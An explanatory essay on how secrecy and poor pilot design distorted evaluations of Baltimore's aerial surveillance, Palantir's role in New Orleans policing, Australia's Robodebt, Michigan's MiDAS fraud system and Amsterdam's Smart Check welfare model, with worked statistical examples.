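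The sociologist Benjamin Snyder watched the analysts at work and found that they could easily follow the wrong person from a homicide scene without realising it. In the University of California Press' *Q&A with Benjamin Snyder, author of "Spy Plane"* (2024), he says this nearly led to the arrest of an innocent person at least once. He adds that much of what went on could not be seen in the interim reports of the police and auditors. McNutt had given Snyder a key card to the operations centre, confident that the public would embrace the technology once it saw how it worked.

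### The audit and the surveys

Even a good comparison is of little use if it misdescribes the system. The police had told the public that analysts would follow people and vehicles to and from crime scenes. The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program* reported that the police largely kept to their announced rules, with significant exceptions. After the flights began, a police lawyer approved what the force called "supplemental requests", which didn't have to start from a crime scene.

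In a brief to the appeals court, the Policing Project (2020) described how analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and tracked the people who came and went. In another case, they followed a vehicle over three days and listed eleven places where it stopped. The company was supposed to delete unused images after 45 days, but if the police asked about a crime and the company had any relevant images, it kept everything the planes had photographed that day.

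This is a serious privacy matter and also affects what the 7-point difference means. If some of the extra arrests depended on following known suspects for days, a city that copied the programme and obeyed the announced rules might get a smaller benefit. The auditors could discover the problem because they had access to the operation while it was running. The Policing Project had announced its audit before the flights began and promised to publish the results.

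The Schaefer Center's survey provided evidence that a secret trial could not have produced. The Center questioned 844 residents in June and July 2020, and 55% supported the programme. However, 45% wrongly believed that the images could identify a person, and 56% that the planes could track someone in real time. The response rate was only 5.2%, and the researchers warned that the respondents did not fully represent the city. Residents who distrust the police may be less willing to answer questions about policing, so true support may be lower.

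*Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (Cotten, Wasileski and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a second survey. Of 356 residents questioned the following spring, after the flights had ended, 55.9% were in support. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because both surveys could be wrong if they missed the same kinds of people.

### How much of the difference secrecy explains

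The 2020 trial produced much better evidence, but secrecy wasn't the only thing that had changed.

| | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Police, the company, the funder and the Police Foundation | Anyone who followed the news |
| Length | About nine weeks of operational flights | Six months |
| Private funding | $360,000 | $3.7 million |
| Planes | One | One, then two |
| Crimes | Included traffic accidents and dirt-bike complaints | Four serious crimes |
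| Evaluation | One limited review | Four outside evaluators |
| City conditions | An ordinary summer | A pandemic and large protests |

More money and time would have improved the evidence from 2016 even if the flights had stayed secret. Political support had also changed. *Big Brother's Bigger Brother* (Snyder, 2020) describes how organisers from poor, mostly minority neighbourhoods campaigned to bring the planes back, partly by presenting them as a way to watch the police.

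The Police Foundation's role is the best evidence that good records were possible despite the secrecy. The foundation, an outside research body, knew about the 2016 flights and expected to review them. It could have asked the police in advance to log what the cameras covered and how each case turned out, without anyone having to tell the public.

Secrecy did exclude the people most likely to demand those records. In 2016, private money allowed the police to bypass the Board of Estimates, which approves the city's contracts. The board voted on the 2020 agreement before the flights began, and that agreement provided for the civil rights audit. Publicity also gave opponents a reason to check the company's claims, such as McNutt's prediction that the planes could cut murders by 20% to 30%.

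Arnold Ventures had paid for both trials, so the funding of the 2020 evaluations might still make a reader suspicious. But the organisation seems not to have insisted on favourable results. After 11 months of work and preliminary research, it decided against further investment, and it declined to pay for similar flights in St. Louis (Arnold Ventures, 2021).

The two trials also tested different things. In 2016 only a small group knew about the plane, so any effect had to come through detectives. In 2020 criminals could also change their behaviour in response. Even with perfect figures from both trials, the difference between their results would not have shown the effect of secrecy alone.

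### What the evaluators measured in New Orleans

Baltimore's evaluators in 2020 knew what they were evaluating, but the two University of Cincinnati academics who studied New Orleans did so without having heard of Palantir's software there.

In *Most Challenging of Contexts*, Corsaro and Engel (2015) evaluated New Orleans's Group Violence Reduction Strategy, a form of focused deterrence, which began in Boston in the 1990s. The police identify the gangs responsible for the most violence and summon some of their members to a meeting, or "call-in". Officials warn them that if anyone in the gang shoots somebody, the police will pursue the whole gang for any crime they can find. Officials also offer help, such as social services. The first call-in took place on 25 October 2012. By March 2014 the police had held five call-ins and warned 158 people from 54 gangs.

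The strategy applied to the whole city, so there were no untreated neighbourhoods to serve as a comparison. Corsaro and Engel turned to other cities. They took 14 with persistently high murder rates and asked whether homicides in New Orleans changed more than homicides elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Their model was, in simplified form:

log(homicides) = a + b₁(New Orleans) + b₂(after) + b₃(New Orleans × after) + log(population)

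The coefficient b₁ measures the usual gap between New Orleans and the other cities, b₂ measures any change that all the cities shared, and b₃ measures the change specific to New Orleans. Because the model uses logarithms, a b₃ of −0.191 means homicides were e^(−0.191), or 0.826, times what they would otherwise have been, a fall of 17.4%.

They repeated the comparison with six cities whose murder rates had been closest to New Orleans's in the three years before the strategy. This helped to address the worry that murders had been unusually high in 2011 and were bound to come down. They also tried different start dates:

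| Years counted as "after" | Change against 14 cities | Change against six cities |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 only | −23% | −31% |
| 2012 and 2013 | −17% | −27% |
| 2011 to 2013 | −8% (not significant) | −21% (not significant) |

The 31.2% figure comes from 2013 alone. Looking at 2013 separately is reasonable, since it was the first full year of the strategy, but 31.2% is also the highest of six estimates.

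Corsaro and Engel then examined monthly figures within New Orleans from January 2008 to March 2014. Their estimate was, by coincidence, again −0.191, a fall of 17.4%. The standard error was 0.085, so the fall could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly 2% to 30%. Homicides involving gang members fell by 32%, while the fall of about 9% in other homicides could have been due to chance. Overall violent crime rose by 14% and property crime by 9%, so a general drop in crime can't explain the fall in homicides.

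That is good evidence that something aimed at gangs had worked. Unfortunately, Palantir's software was aimed at the same people.

### A cause that nobody could test for

The mayor signed the agreement with Palantir on 23 February 2012, eight months before the first call-in. An analyst used the software to produce a list of about 3,900 high-risk people from police stops, past crimes, social media and other records. The Verge reported that the police used such lists to choose whom to call in. Police officials later said they had never used their ranked list, so the software's influence remains in dispute. Corsaro and Engel could not investigate that influence because they did not know about the software, or that a gang database they had helped to design fed into it.

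How they handled another programme shows what they could have done. New Orleans was also running CURE Violence, which sends outreach workers to calm disputes before they turn into shootings. Corsaro and Engel knew that it operated in one area, Central City, so they analysed that area separately. In the rest of New Orleans, homicides fell by 17.5%, about as much as in the whole city. CURE Violence therefore couldn't have caused most of the decline.

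The Verge misread this test by confusing two programmes. The one in Central City was CURE Violence, while the call-ins covered the whole city, where homicides fell significantly. The Verge reported that the neighbourhoods "targeted by the program" had seen no significant fall in homicides, and concluded that the study did not confirm Palantir's claims that data-driven work had reduced violence. The names probably contributed to the confusion, because CURE Violence used to be called CeaseFire and focused deterrence comes from Boston's Operation Ceasefire.

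The result for Central City is also too uncertain to show that nothing happened there. The estimate was a fall of 12%, but its standard error was so large that the data fit anything from a fall of about 60% to a doubling. The Verge was nevertheless right that the study didn't confirm Palantir's claims, and it couldn't have, because its authors didn't know Palantir was involved.

How much could the omission matter? Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software contributed −0.05 to the coefficient of −0.191. The rest of the strategy would then account for −0.141:

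e^(−0.141) = 0.868, a fall of about 13%

So if New Orleans would otherwise have had 100 murders, the rest of the strategy would have cut them to 87, and the software would have cut them further to 83. A hidden tool could also do harm, for instance by sending officers after the wrong people. If its contribution were +0.05, the rest of the strategy would have cut murders by 21%, and the published figure would be too low.

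The difference between 13% and 17% is small compared with the study's range of 2% to 30%. But more data would reduce the statistical uncertainty and not the error from a hidden programme, so a larger study might produce a wrong estimate with a narrower range.

### Rival cause or missing ingredient

This calculation treats the software as a separate cause, like the patrols on the brightly lit streets, and that may be a mistake. If the police used the software only to decide whom to summon, it was part of the strategy. Corsaro and Engel's estimate of the whole package would then be correct, but their description of it would be incomplete. They did report that the police had hired an intelligence analyst and studied gang networks, so they knew about the kind of work the software did, even if they did not know about the software itself.

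The error would then affect other cities. A police chief elsewhere who read the study and organised the same meetings without the software might get worse results because officers chose the wrong people, or might get the same results and save a lot of money. The chief couldn't tell from the study which was more likely.

If detectives also used the software for work unconnected with the call-ins, it becomes a rival cause. Ronal Serpas, the police chief at the time, told The Verge that the connections it revealed were valuable to anyone carrying out an investigation. According to an internal Palantir presentation, 83 alleged gang members were indicted between November 2012 and March 2014. Some of those indictments may have been the punishment threatened at the call-ins, and others may have been unrelated. Corsaro and Engel acknowledged that, even among the measures they knew about, they couldn't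 separate the effect of frightening people from the effect of locking them up.

Most of the evidence on timing favours the call-ins over the software as the explanation for the fall in homicides. Corsaro and Engel checked their method by testing other start dates for the strategy, chosen at random. These included March 2012, just after the Palantir agreement, and May 2012. Neither produced a significant fall in homicides. So there is no sign that murders dropped as soon as the city had access to the software, although the police may not have begun using it straight away. Serpas recalled that the analyst who first ran the network analysis did so from 2013 to 2015, which would be too late to explain a fall that began in November 2012.

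Later results suggest the same conclusion. *Assessing the Long-Term Impact of Focused Deterrence in New Orleans* (Corsaro, Ozer and colleagues, 2019) found that the reduction in gun violence was greatest by the end of 2013 and steadily faded after 2014. The police had given most of their warnings in the first 15 months and held no formal call-ins in 2016, but they kept access to Palantir's software until 2018. If the software had been enough by itself, the improvement should have lasted longer, unless the police had also stopped using it well.

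Similar strategies have also coincided with falls in violence in other cities, including Boston, Cincinnati and Chicago. A recent study found that Baltimore's version had reduced homicides to about 25% below the expected level between 2022 and 2025, according to Conduit Street's *New Research Links Baltimore City's Violence Reduction Strategy To Declining Crime* (2026). It therefore seems likely that the call-ins caused much of the fall in violence in New Orleans, but this evidence is indirect. The police could have provided direct evidence by telling the evaluators when officers first used the software and which people it had identified. Corsaro and Engel could then have compared the gangs the software identified with those officers identified themselves.

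### How the error spreads

Corsaro and Engel linked the fall in murders to the call-ins, but Palantir also claimed credit for it. In an August 2014 email to the Chicago police, the company advertised its "proven outcomes in supporting homicide reduction in New Orleans". Chicago didn't buy the software, but a buyer who had seen the pitch and then read Corsaro and Engel's study might have taken it as independent confirmation.

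The study's readers had no warning of the hidden programme either. Corsaro and Engel explain that rigorous systematic reviews usually accept evaluations that score at least 3 out of 5 on a scale of research quality. A study that compares several places, or follows one place over time, can score a 3. The scale measures a study's design, which looks just as good when a programme is hidden. A reviewer could therefore follow all the rules and include the New Orleans result without learning about the programme.

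The problem can continue after the secret is out. Corsaro, Ozer and colleagues submitted their follow-up in 2019, more than a year after The Verge had exposed the software and interviewed Corsaro about it. In the executive summary, they repeat their earlier finding, call the strategy "objectively successful" and don't mention Palantir. They also recommend that cities consider an integrated data system that uses the social networks of recent victims and offenders to sort people by risk. New Orleans had been using a very similar system since the strategy began.

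A hidden programme can distort studies of places that never used it. In 2012 the company behind Baltimore's planes tested them over Compton, California, for the Los Angeles County sheriff, without telling residents or elected leaders. A researcher who chose Compton that year as a city without aerial surveillance would have been wrong. Baltimore was one of the six cities that Corsaro and Engel compared with New Orleans. Their data stopped in 2013, three years before the secret flights over Baltimore. If they had continued the comparison to 2016 and the plane had prevented some murders in Baltimore, the New Orleans strategy would have looked less effective than it was.

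## Counting wrong decisions when people do not know they were scored

A hidden programme misled evaluators in New Orleans about what had reduced the murder rate. Secrecy can also conceal how many people a system has wronged. Suppose a welfare agency's software flags 1,000 people as likely fraudsters, but 600 have done nothing wrong. Those 600 flags are false positives. The agency can discover a false positive in three ways: the person objects, a caseworker checks the evidence, or an auditor re-examines a random sample of flagged cases.

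An agency can find wrong decisions through objections with little effort, because the people it has accused do most of the work. But people can't object to a flag they don't know about, and they may not object to one they don't understand.

### Why the recorded error rate falls when fewer people object

An objection appears in the agency's statistics as an error only if the flag was wrong, the person contested it and the reviewer agreed:

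recorded error rate = true error rate × share who contest × share of valid contests upheld

The true error rate here is the share of flags that are wrong, and the share who contest is the share of wrongly flagged people who do so. Suppose 30% of the 600 contest, and 80% of those win:

600 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 144

The agency records 144 errors in 1,000 flags, or 14.4%, when the true figure is 60%. If it keeps the software secret and only 3% contest, it records about 14 errors, or 1.4%. The true error rate is still 60%, but a manager who looks only at recorded errors will think the software makes a tenth as many mistakes as before.

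Counting only the errors that people successfully contest can make a fair system look unfair, or hide real unfairness. Two groups might each have 1,000 flagged people, 600 of them flagged wrongly. In the first group, 40% of the wrongly flagged people contest the decision. In the second, only 10% do, perhaps because fewer of them can easily read the agency's letters. If 80% of contests succeed in both groups, the agency records 192 errors in the first group and 48 in the second. The first group appears to suffer four times as many errors, and an agency that used these figures to improve its software would try to correct a difference in error rates that doesn't exist.

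The agency could in principle work backwards if it knew that 3% of wrongly flagged people contest and 80% of those win. It would divide 1.44% by 0.03 × 0.80 and recover the true 60%. But to know what share of wrongly flagged people contest, it would first have to know how many people were wrongly flagged.

### Re-checking cases at random

An auditor can avoid this circle by picking 100 of the 1,000 flagged cases at random and investigating each of them properly. About 60 will turn out to be wrong. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is:

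√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percentage points

Roughly 19 samples in 20 would give an estimate between 50% and 70%. That range is wide, but all of it is far above 1.4%, and the method works even if nobody objects. Checking 400 cases from a larger caseload would halve the standard error. The auditor could also compare two groups by checking 100 cases from each, but the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so only a large gap would show up clearly.

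The auditor has to look at evidence that the software didn't use, because repeating the software's calculation on the same data will confirm nearly every flag. For a benefit claim, the auditor may need to get payslips from an employer or ask the claimant, who would then learn of the investigation. An agency can still make these checks without announcing its pilot to everyone, so secrecy does less damage to a random check than to a count of complaints.

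### Cases that nobody investigated

Checking flagged cases doesn't show how many guilty people the software missed. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an agency knows the outcome only for cases that somebody investigated, and it seldom chooses those at random. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions partly avoids the problem by sending some low-risk requests for review.

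Each year, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with what employers had told the tax office. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies annually, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. The department could investigate only about 20,000 of them, and it chose the ones that looked riskiest.

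Suppose 80% of the investigated cases involved a real overpayment. The other 280,000 cases looked less risky, so that rate may not apply to them. If their true rate were 30%, they would include 84,000 overpayments, compared with 224,000 at the 80% rate. Investigating all of them would mean investigating 196,000 people who had not been overpaid.

The department's actual reasoning seems to have had a similar flaw. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, criticised the apparent assumption that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies must mean many undiscovered debts, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The Commission pointed out that a discrepancy isn't necessarily an overpayment, and that the 20,000 or so reviews each year had probably already found most of the money.

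Disclosure alone does not solve the problem of selective labels, because the labels it adds are not a random sample. If an agency announces its software, more wrongly flagged people will object, which reveals more of the errors. But someone whose undeclared earnings the software missed has no reason to come forward. The people who do object also differ from those who don't, since they may have better records, more free time or larger debts.

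### How Robodebt turned silence into debt

The department's plan for the uninvestigated cases became known as Robodebt. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The department wrote to people whose figures didn't match and asked them to explain. If someone didn't reply, it divided the total evenly among the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

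Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, then claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. If the tax record covers the whole year, averaging assigns A$500 to each fortnight. The student then appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, and to owe money.

Something similar happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. Her tax record showed a full year's work at a business she had left in November. When she didn't answer the first letter, the department billed her A$5,874.53, which it later reduced to zero.

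The department had used averaging before, but only as a last resort. Its staff first asked the person for payslips and then, if necessary, required the employer to provide payroll records. Under Robodebt, staff stopped asking employers, and the person had to find evidence that could be five years old or more.

### What the 2015 pilot tested

A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. Glenn's report places the pilot before the government's approval, but the official outline of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report says the pilot started in April. If the later date is right, the pilot failed Jowell's test that a trial should inform a decision ministers have not yet made. On 1 July, the department began applying the new approach by hand to 100,000 cases. The pilot's final report is dated eight weeks later, too late to inform that step either.

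The pilot covered 1,000 people in its first phase and 1,600 in its second. The department wanted to know whether staff should calculate a debt before or during a phone call, whether a call centre could handle the work, and how people would respond to a new letter. These are sensible questions for what Jowell called a process pilot. Nothing in Glenn's summary suggests that anyone checked a sample of the debts against payslips. The department later told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high.

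The pilot produced a clear warning, because only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter. According to a brief cited in The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*, 58% of the first 1,000 people did not respond. In a May 2015 email, a director in the compliance branch suggested that people who did not respond were "satisfied with the information in the letter". He later accepted that some might never have received it.

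The department also noted that the appeal rate, about 2% (45 appeals), was below normal. Nine people withdrew their appeals, and reviewers had finished eight of the others by the time of the final report. They changed the decision in seven of the eight, cancelling two debts and altering five. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, so they aren't evidence of seven false accusations. But because few people appealed and nearly all the completed reviews changed the decision, someone should also check the cases of people who didn't appeal.

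About 70% of the pilot's interventions led to a debt, which would be roughly 1,800 debts. Seven corrections among those debts would give a recorded error rate of about 0.4%. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme repeated the pilot's results, 60% of interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

That 60% appears to be the share of people who had not replied, and whose debts would therefore rest on averages, not a measured error rate. Some of those debts would have been correct, and others too small. But half of the people who did reply accepted the tax office's figures, and under the later online system accepting them also led to averaging. Only checking a random sample of debts could have shown how many were wrong.

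### The limited release and the warnings before launch

In July 2016 the department released about 1,000 cases into a new online system. Scott Britton, the manager of the compliance branch, later said the system was not ready to go further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records his evidence that the pilot had exposed serious faults in the software and the letters, and that many people could not deal with the department online. Britton resisted pressure to launch until he went on leave that September. While he was away, the department ended the pilot and launched the full system. LSJ, a lawyers' society journal, reported that by Christmas the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

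Other warnings didn't depend on the trial. In June 2016 officials circulated an extract from the department's own manual, which explained that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked for only part of the year. The same month, an internal email reported that a tribunal had set aside a debt in a case that depended on whether the department needed verified fortnightly pay. In November an internal report noted a pattern in the appeals but did not treat it as a concern.

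Challenges to decisions were a poor warning of errors, partly because valid challenges could fail. Glenn describes a woman, Ms D, who asked online for a review of a A$2,203 debt. She said she got a text message at two the next morning saying the department had upheld it. After she handed in her payslips and asked again, the debt fell to A$332. If the outcome had been recorded after the first review, the original decision would have counted as correct.

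Successful challenges could also go uncounted. The department often corrected a debt through a "reassessment" without recording a complaint, and Glenn thought this might explain why it had so few complaints on record while complaints to the Ombudsman's office were rising significantly.

In June 2016 a tribunal member upheld a debt calculated by averaging because there was no evidence that the calculation was wrong. That November, in what appears to be the same case, the department's lawyers advised it to waive the whole A$2,495. They correctly pointed out that defending the appeal would cost more than the debt, but also warned that the hearing might raise the method of calculation. A settlement gave the claimant everything he wanted, so there was no ruling that other people could use.

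### What the government hid, and from whom

Robodebt was partly public, unlike Baltimore's first flights. The government included the measure in its 2015–16 budget, the department told a Senate committee that it had found about 1,080,000 discrepancies, and the people it pursued were supposed to receive a letter. But ministers, the Ombudsman and the public could not see several important facts.

| What the government withheld | From whom | How it came out |
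|---|---|---|
| The use of averaging | The Cabinet committee, and people whose letters did not explain it | Complaints and press reports in late 2016 |
| Legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be unlawful | The Cabinet committee, and at first the Ombudsman | Officials gave it to the Ombudsman in 2017 with a false explanation, which the Royal Commission later exposed |
| The pilot's results | The public | Glenn's summary in April 2017 |

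The proposal that went to the Cabinet committee promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had deliberately misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had deliberately misled the Ombudsman two years later. It found that the other four people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

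Outsiders also struggled to examine the department's estimates. In *Business case and pilot for data matching*, Warren asked in 2017 for the business case and the sampling method, and the department wanted to charge for the documents. Warren objected that a Senate inquiry was already examining the scheme, so the public interest in the documents was hard to deny.

Hiding the method discouraged valid objections, because a person could read the letter carefully and still miss the mistake. The letter asked people to "confirm" their income. Mr S, a security guard whose shifts varied, confirmed his annual total because it was correct. He didn't realise that the department would spread it evenly over his period of employment, and he received a bill for A$3,777. After he supplied more detail, the department reduced the bill to zero.

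Besides secrecy, poor communication was an obstacle. While Ms B was overseas, the department sent her letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Until January 2017 the letters didn't give a telephone number for the team that could help. A clear explanation of averaging would have helped Mr S, but it could have helped Ms B only if someone had reached her.

### An audit that could not see the error

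In April 2017 Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services). That qualification matters because, if the available information was an annual total, the system could divide it correctly and still get a person's fortnightly income wrong.

About 20% of people who received a Robodebt letter turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the discrepancy. Critics called this the scheme's error rate. Glenn rejected that label because asking someone a question isn't the same as billing them, and found it reassuring that the share had been similar under the old manual system.

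The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the old system handled the riskiest cases, while the new one also covered less risky ones. Glenn acknowledged in a footnote that these might include more discrepancies that were not debts, so the share of people cleared should probably have risen. If it stayed at 20%, one possible reason is that the new system did not clear people whom the old one would have cleared using an employer's payroll records.

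Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied. This would have come close to the random check described above if the testers had looked for the missing payslips. He also recommended a full evaluation before any further expansion, which he said should be gradual.

The scheme grew instead. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews before 2017, another 681,292 under the version that began early that year, and 247,459 under a third version from October 2018. The department stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser found that aspects of the method broke social security law.

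The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It did this whether or not a particular debt was too high, so even the refunds can't be used to work out the true error rate.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions and publication of the rules behind them. These measures would help more people contest wrong decisions. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated systems. That body could check the cases of people who still did not object.

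### What Michigan found when it reopened its cases

Michigan re-examined individual decisions. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that could find a person guilty of benefit fraud without an employee reviewing the case. By mid-2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to people it accused, which prevented them from appealing in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the audit also found the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Among the people who did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases.

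As in Australia's pilot, that result was a reason to investigate further, but it couldn't show what had happened to everyone else. The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and later reopened old cases. A review of some of those cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The agency's director, Dale (2023), later repeated that figure in a letter to the auditor.

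A further review produced a much lower rate. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two rates presumably differ because they come from different sets of cases. Applied to all 53,633 flags, the first rate would mean about 50,000 wrong accusations and the second about 25,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because neither set appears to have been a random sample. A few hundred cases drawn at random during the system's first months would have given a better estimate much sooner. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

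In 72% of the reversals counted that May, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and treated the result as proof that they had worked while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. During the review, the agency overturned such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers were often reluctant to supply them.

In Michigan's review, missing evidence counted against the agency, so some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud that nobody could prove. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, missing evidence had counted against the person. The same incomplete file could therefore be an error under Michigan's rule and a correct decision under Robodebt's.

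An auditor who re-checks a random sample of flags will also find some that remain unclear, and should report them separately. If 50 of 100 flags prove wrong, 30 prove right and 20 remain unclear, the error rate is between 50% and 70%, before allowing for sampling error.

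## What affected people can tell a pilot: Amsterdam's welfare model

A random re-check can show how many of a system's flags are wrong, but not whether the people the system scores would accept it if it made fewer mistakes or whether they object to something else. More than a year before Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check on live applications, it put these questions to a council that included welfare recipients. The city also tested the model on earlier applications and gave its code to journalists. Even so, after the live pilot, people disagreed about whether the model was any better than the caseworkers whose screening it took over.

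### How Smart Check scored applications

Amsterdam staff screened welfare applications for mistakes and passed doubtful ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Smart Check, the city's model, imitated the screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people but reject a higher share of those it investigated, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers.

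The model used 15 features to give each application a risk score, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score, so staff could see why it had flagged an application. Gender and ethnic background were not among the features, but the designers knew that other features could stand in for them. For instance, if migrants more often share a home, housing data partly reveals who is a migrant.

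The city trained the model on past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so the model could learn the caseworkers' biases.

More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. This affects what a score means. A score of 0.56 looks like a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation, and in training data split evenly between doubtful and sound applications, that could be right. For every 56 doubtful applications with that score, there would be 44 sound ones. But suppose only 7% of real applications are doubtful. Sound applications are then about 13 times as common, relative to doubtful ones, as they were in training. If nothing else differs, the chance that an application with the same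 score is doubtful becomes:

56 ÷ (56 + 44 × 93/7) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

A city that kept the threshold at 0.56 would therefore investigate many people for no good reason.

### A test without consequences

In what it called the pre-pilot, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, and their conclusions had no effect on the applicants. Much like a hospital's silent test, this let the city find the model's faults before they led to anyone being investigated.

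Lighthouse Reports published these error rates for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The third row is the product of the first two. For non-Dutch applicants:

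53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%

A larger share of non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants faced a needless investigation, because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often. Each flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, however, which might suggest that the model was unfair to Dutch people. The city decided to judge fairness by the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

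That choice can hide unequal treatment of applicants who had done nothing wrong. Only about 40% of the non-Dutch applications counted as sound (17.68% divided by 43.88%), compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, it would have met the city's standard but still flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. The tested applications also bore little resemblance to ordinary ones, since about half of them counted as worth investigating.

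The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center reported that the model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city then also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Without this check, critics could have compared the model only with an imaginary process that treated everyone equally.

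### Correcting one bias

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among sound applications. This weakened the link between deserving investigation and having a non-Western nationality, which made the model less likely to rely on features correlated with nationality.

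The correction worked on the pre-pilot data, where the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as the second row of the table shows. One likely reason is that a model that flags fewer non-Dutch people drops its least certain flags first, so the remaining flags are more often right. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for, also widened.

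Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, warned that balancing nationalities could still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. The city could keep testing narrower groups, but each would contain fewer people, so the results would become less reliable.

### A live pilot without a comparison

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on incoming applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

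The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had hoped for fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly any better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. According to the city's platform, however, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

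A side-by-side comparison could have settled much of this disagreement, but the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' initial screening. The city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' record on earlier applications, which may have come from people in different circumstances.

The Pulitzer Center reported that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the pilot in its Algorithm Register, suggests that this review was not an independent comparison. The model labelled each application first, and an employee then checked the ones it had flagged. Unlike their counterparts at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, these employees knew how the model had labelled each application. Amsterdam relied on training and written instructions to stop them from trusting the model too much.

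Applications that the model did not flag went to staff who handled ordinary claims and could still refer them for investigation. This safeguard was useful, but it could reveal only the missed cases that those staff noticed.

The city could have kept the comparison by randomly assigning half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers working as before. Investigators who did not know the source of each referral could then have judged the referrals from both groups, along with a random sample of unflagged applications. This would have taken more work, but the city would have had to hide the pilot only from those investigators.

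Even with a good comparison, 1,600 applications might not have been enough to measure bias. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.2%). The rate for women is 22% higher, but the gap is only 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same relative difference would be much harder to attribute to chance.

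The correction may have gone too far on nationality, but that doesn't explain the reversal between men and women, because the city had not tried to correct for gender. That reversal could be due to chance, or to changes since the earlier test in the applications or the employees' judgements of them.

### What the Participation Council objected to

Amsterdam's Participation Council was a group of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups who advised the city on work and welfare. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, explaining what data it used, how they had tested it for bias and how it would change staff's work. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop Smart Check.

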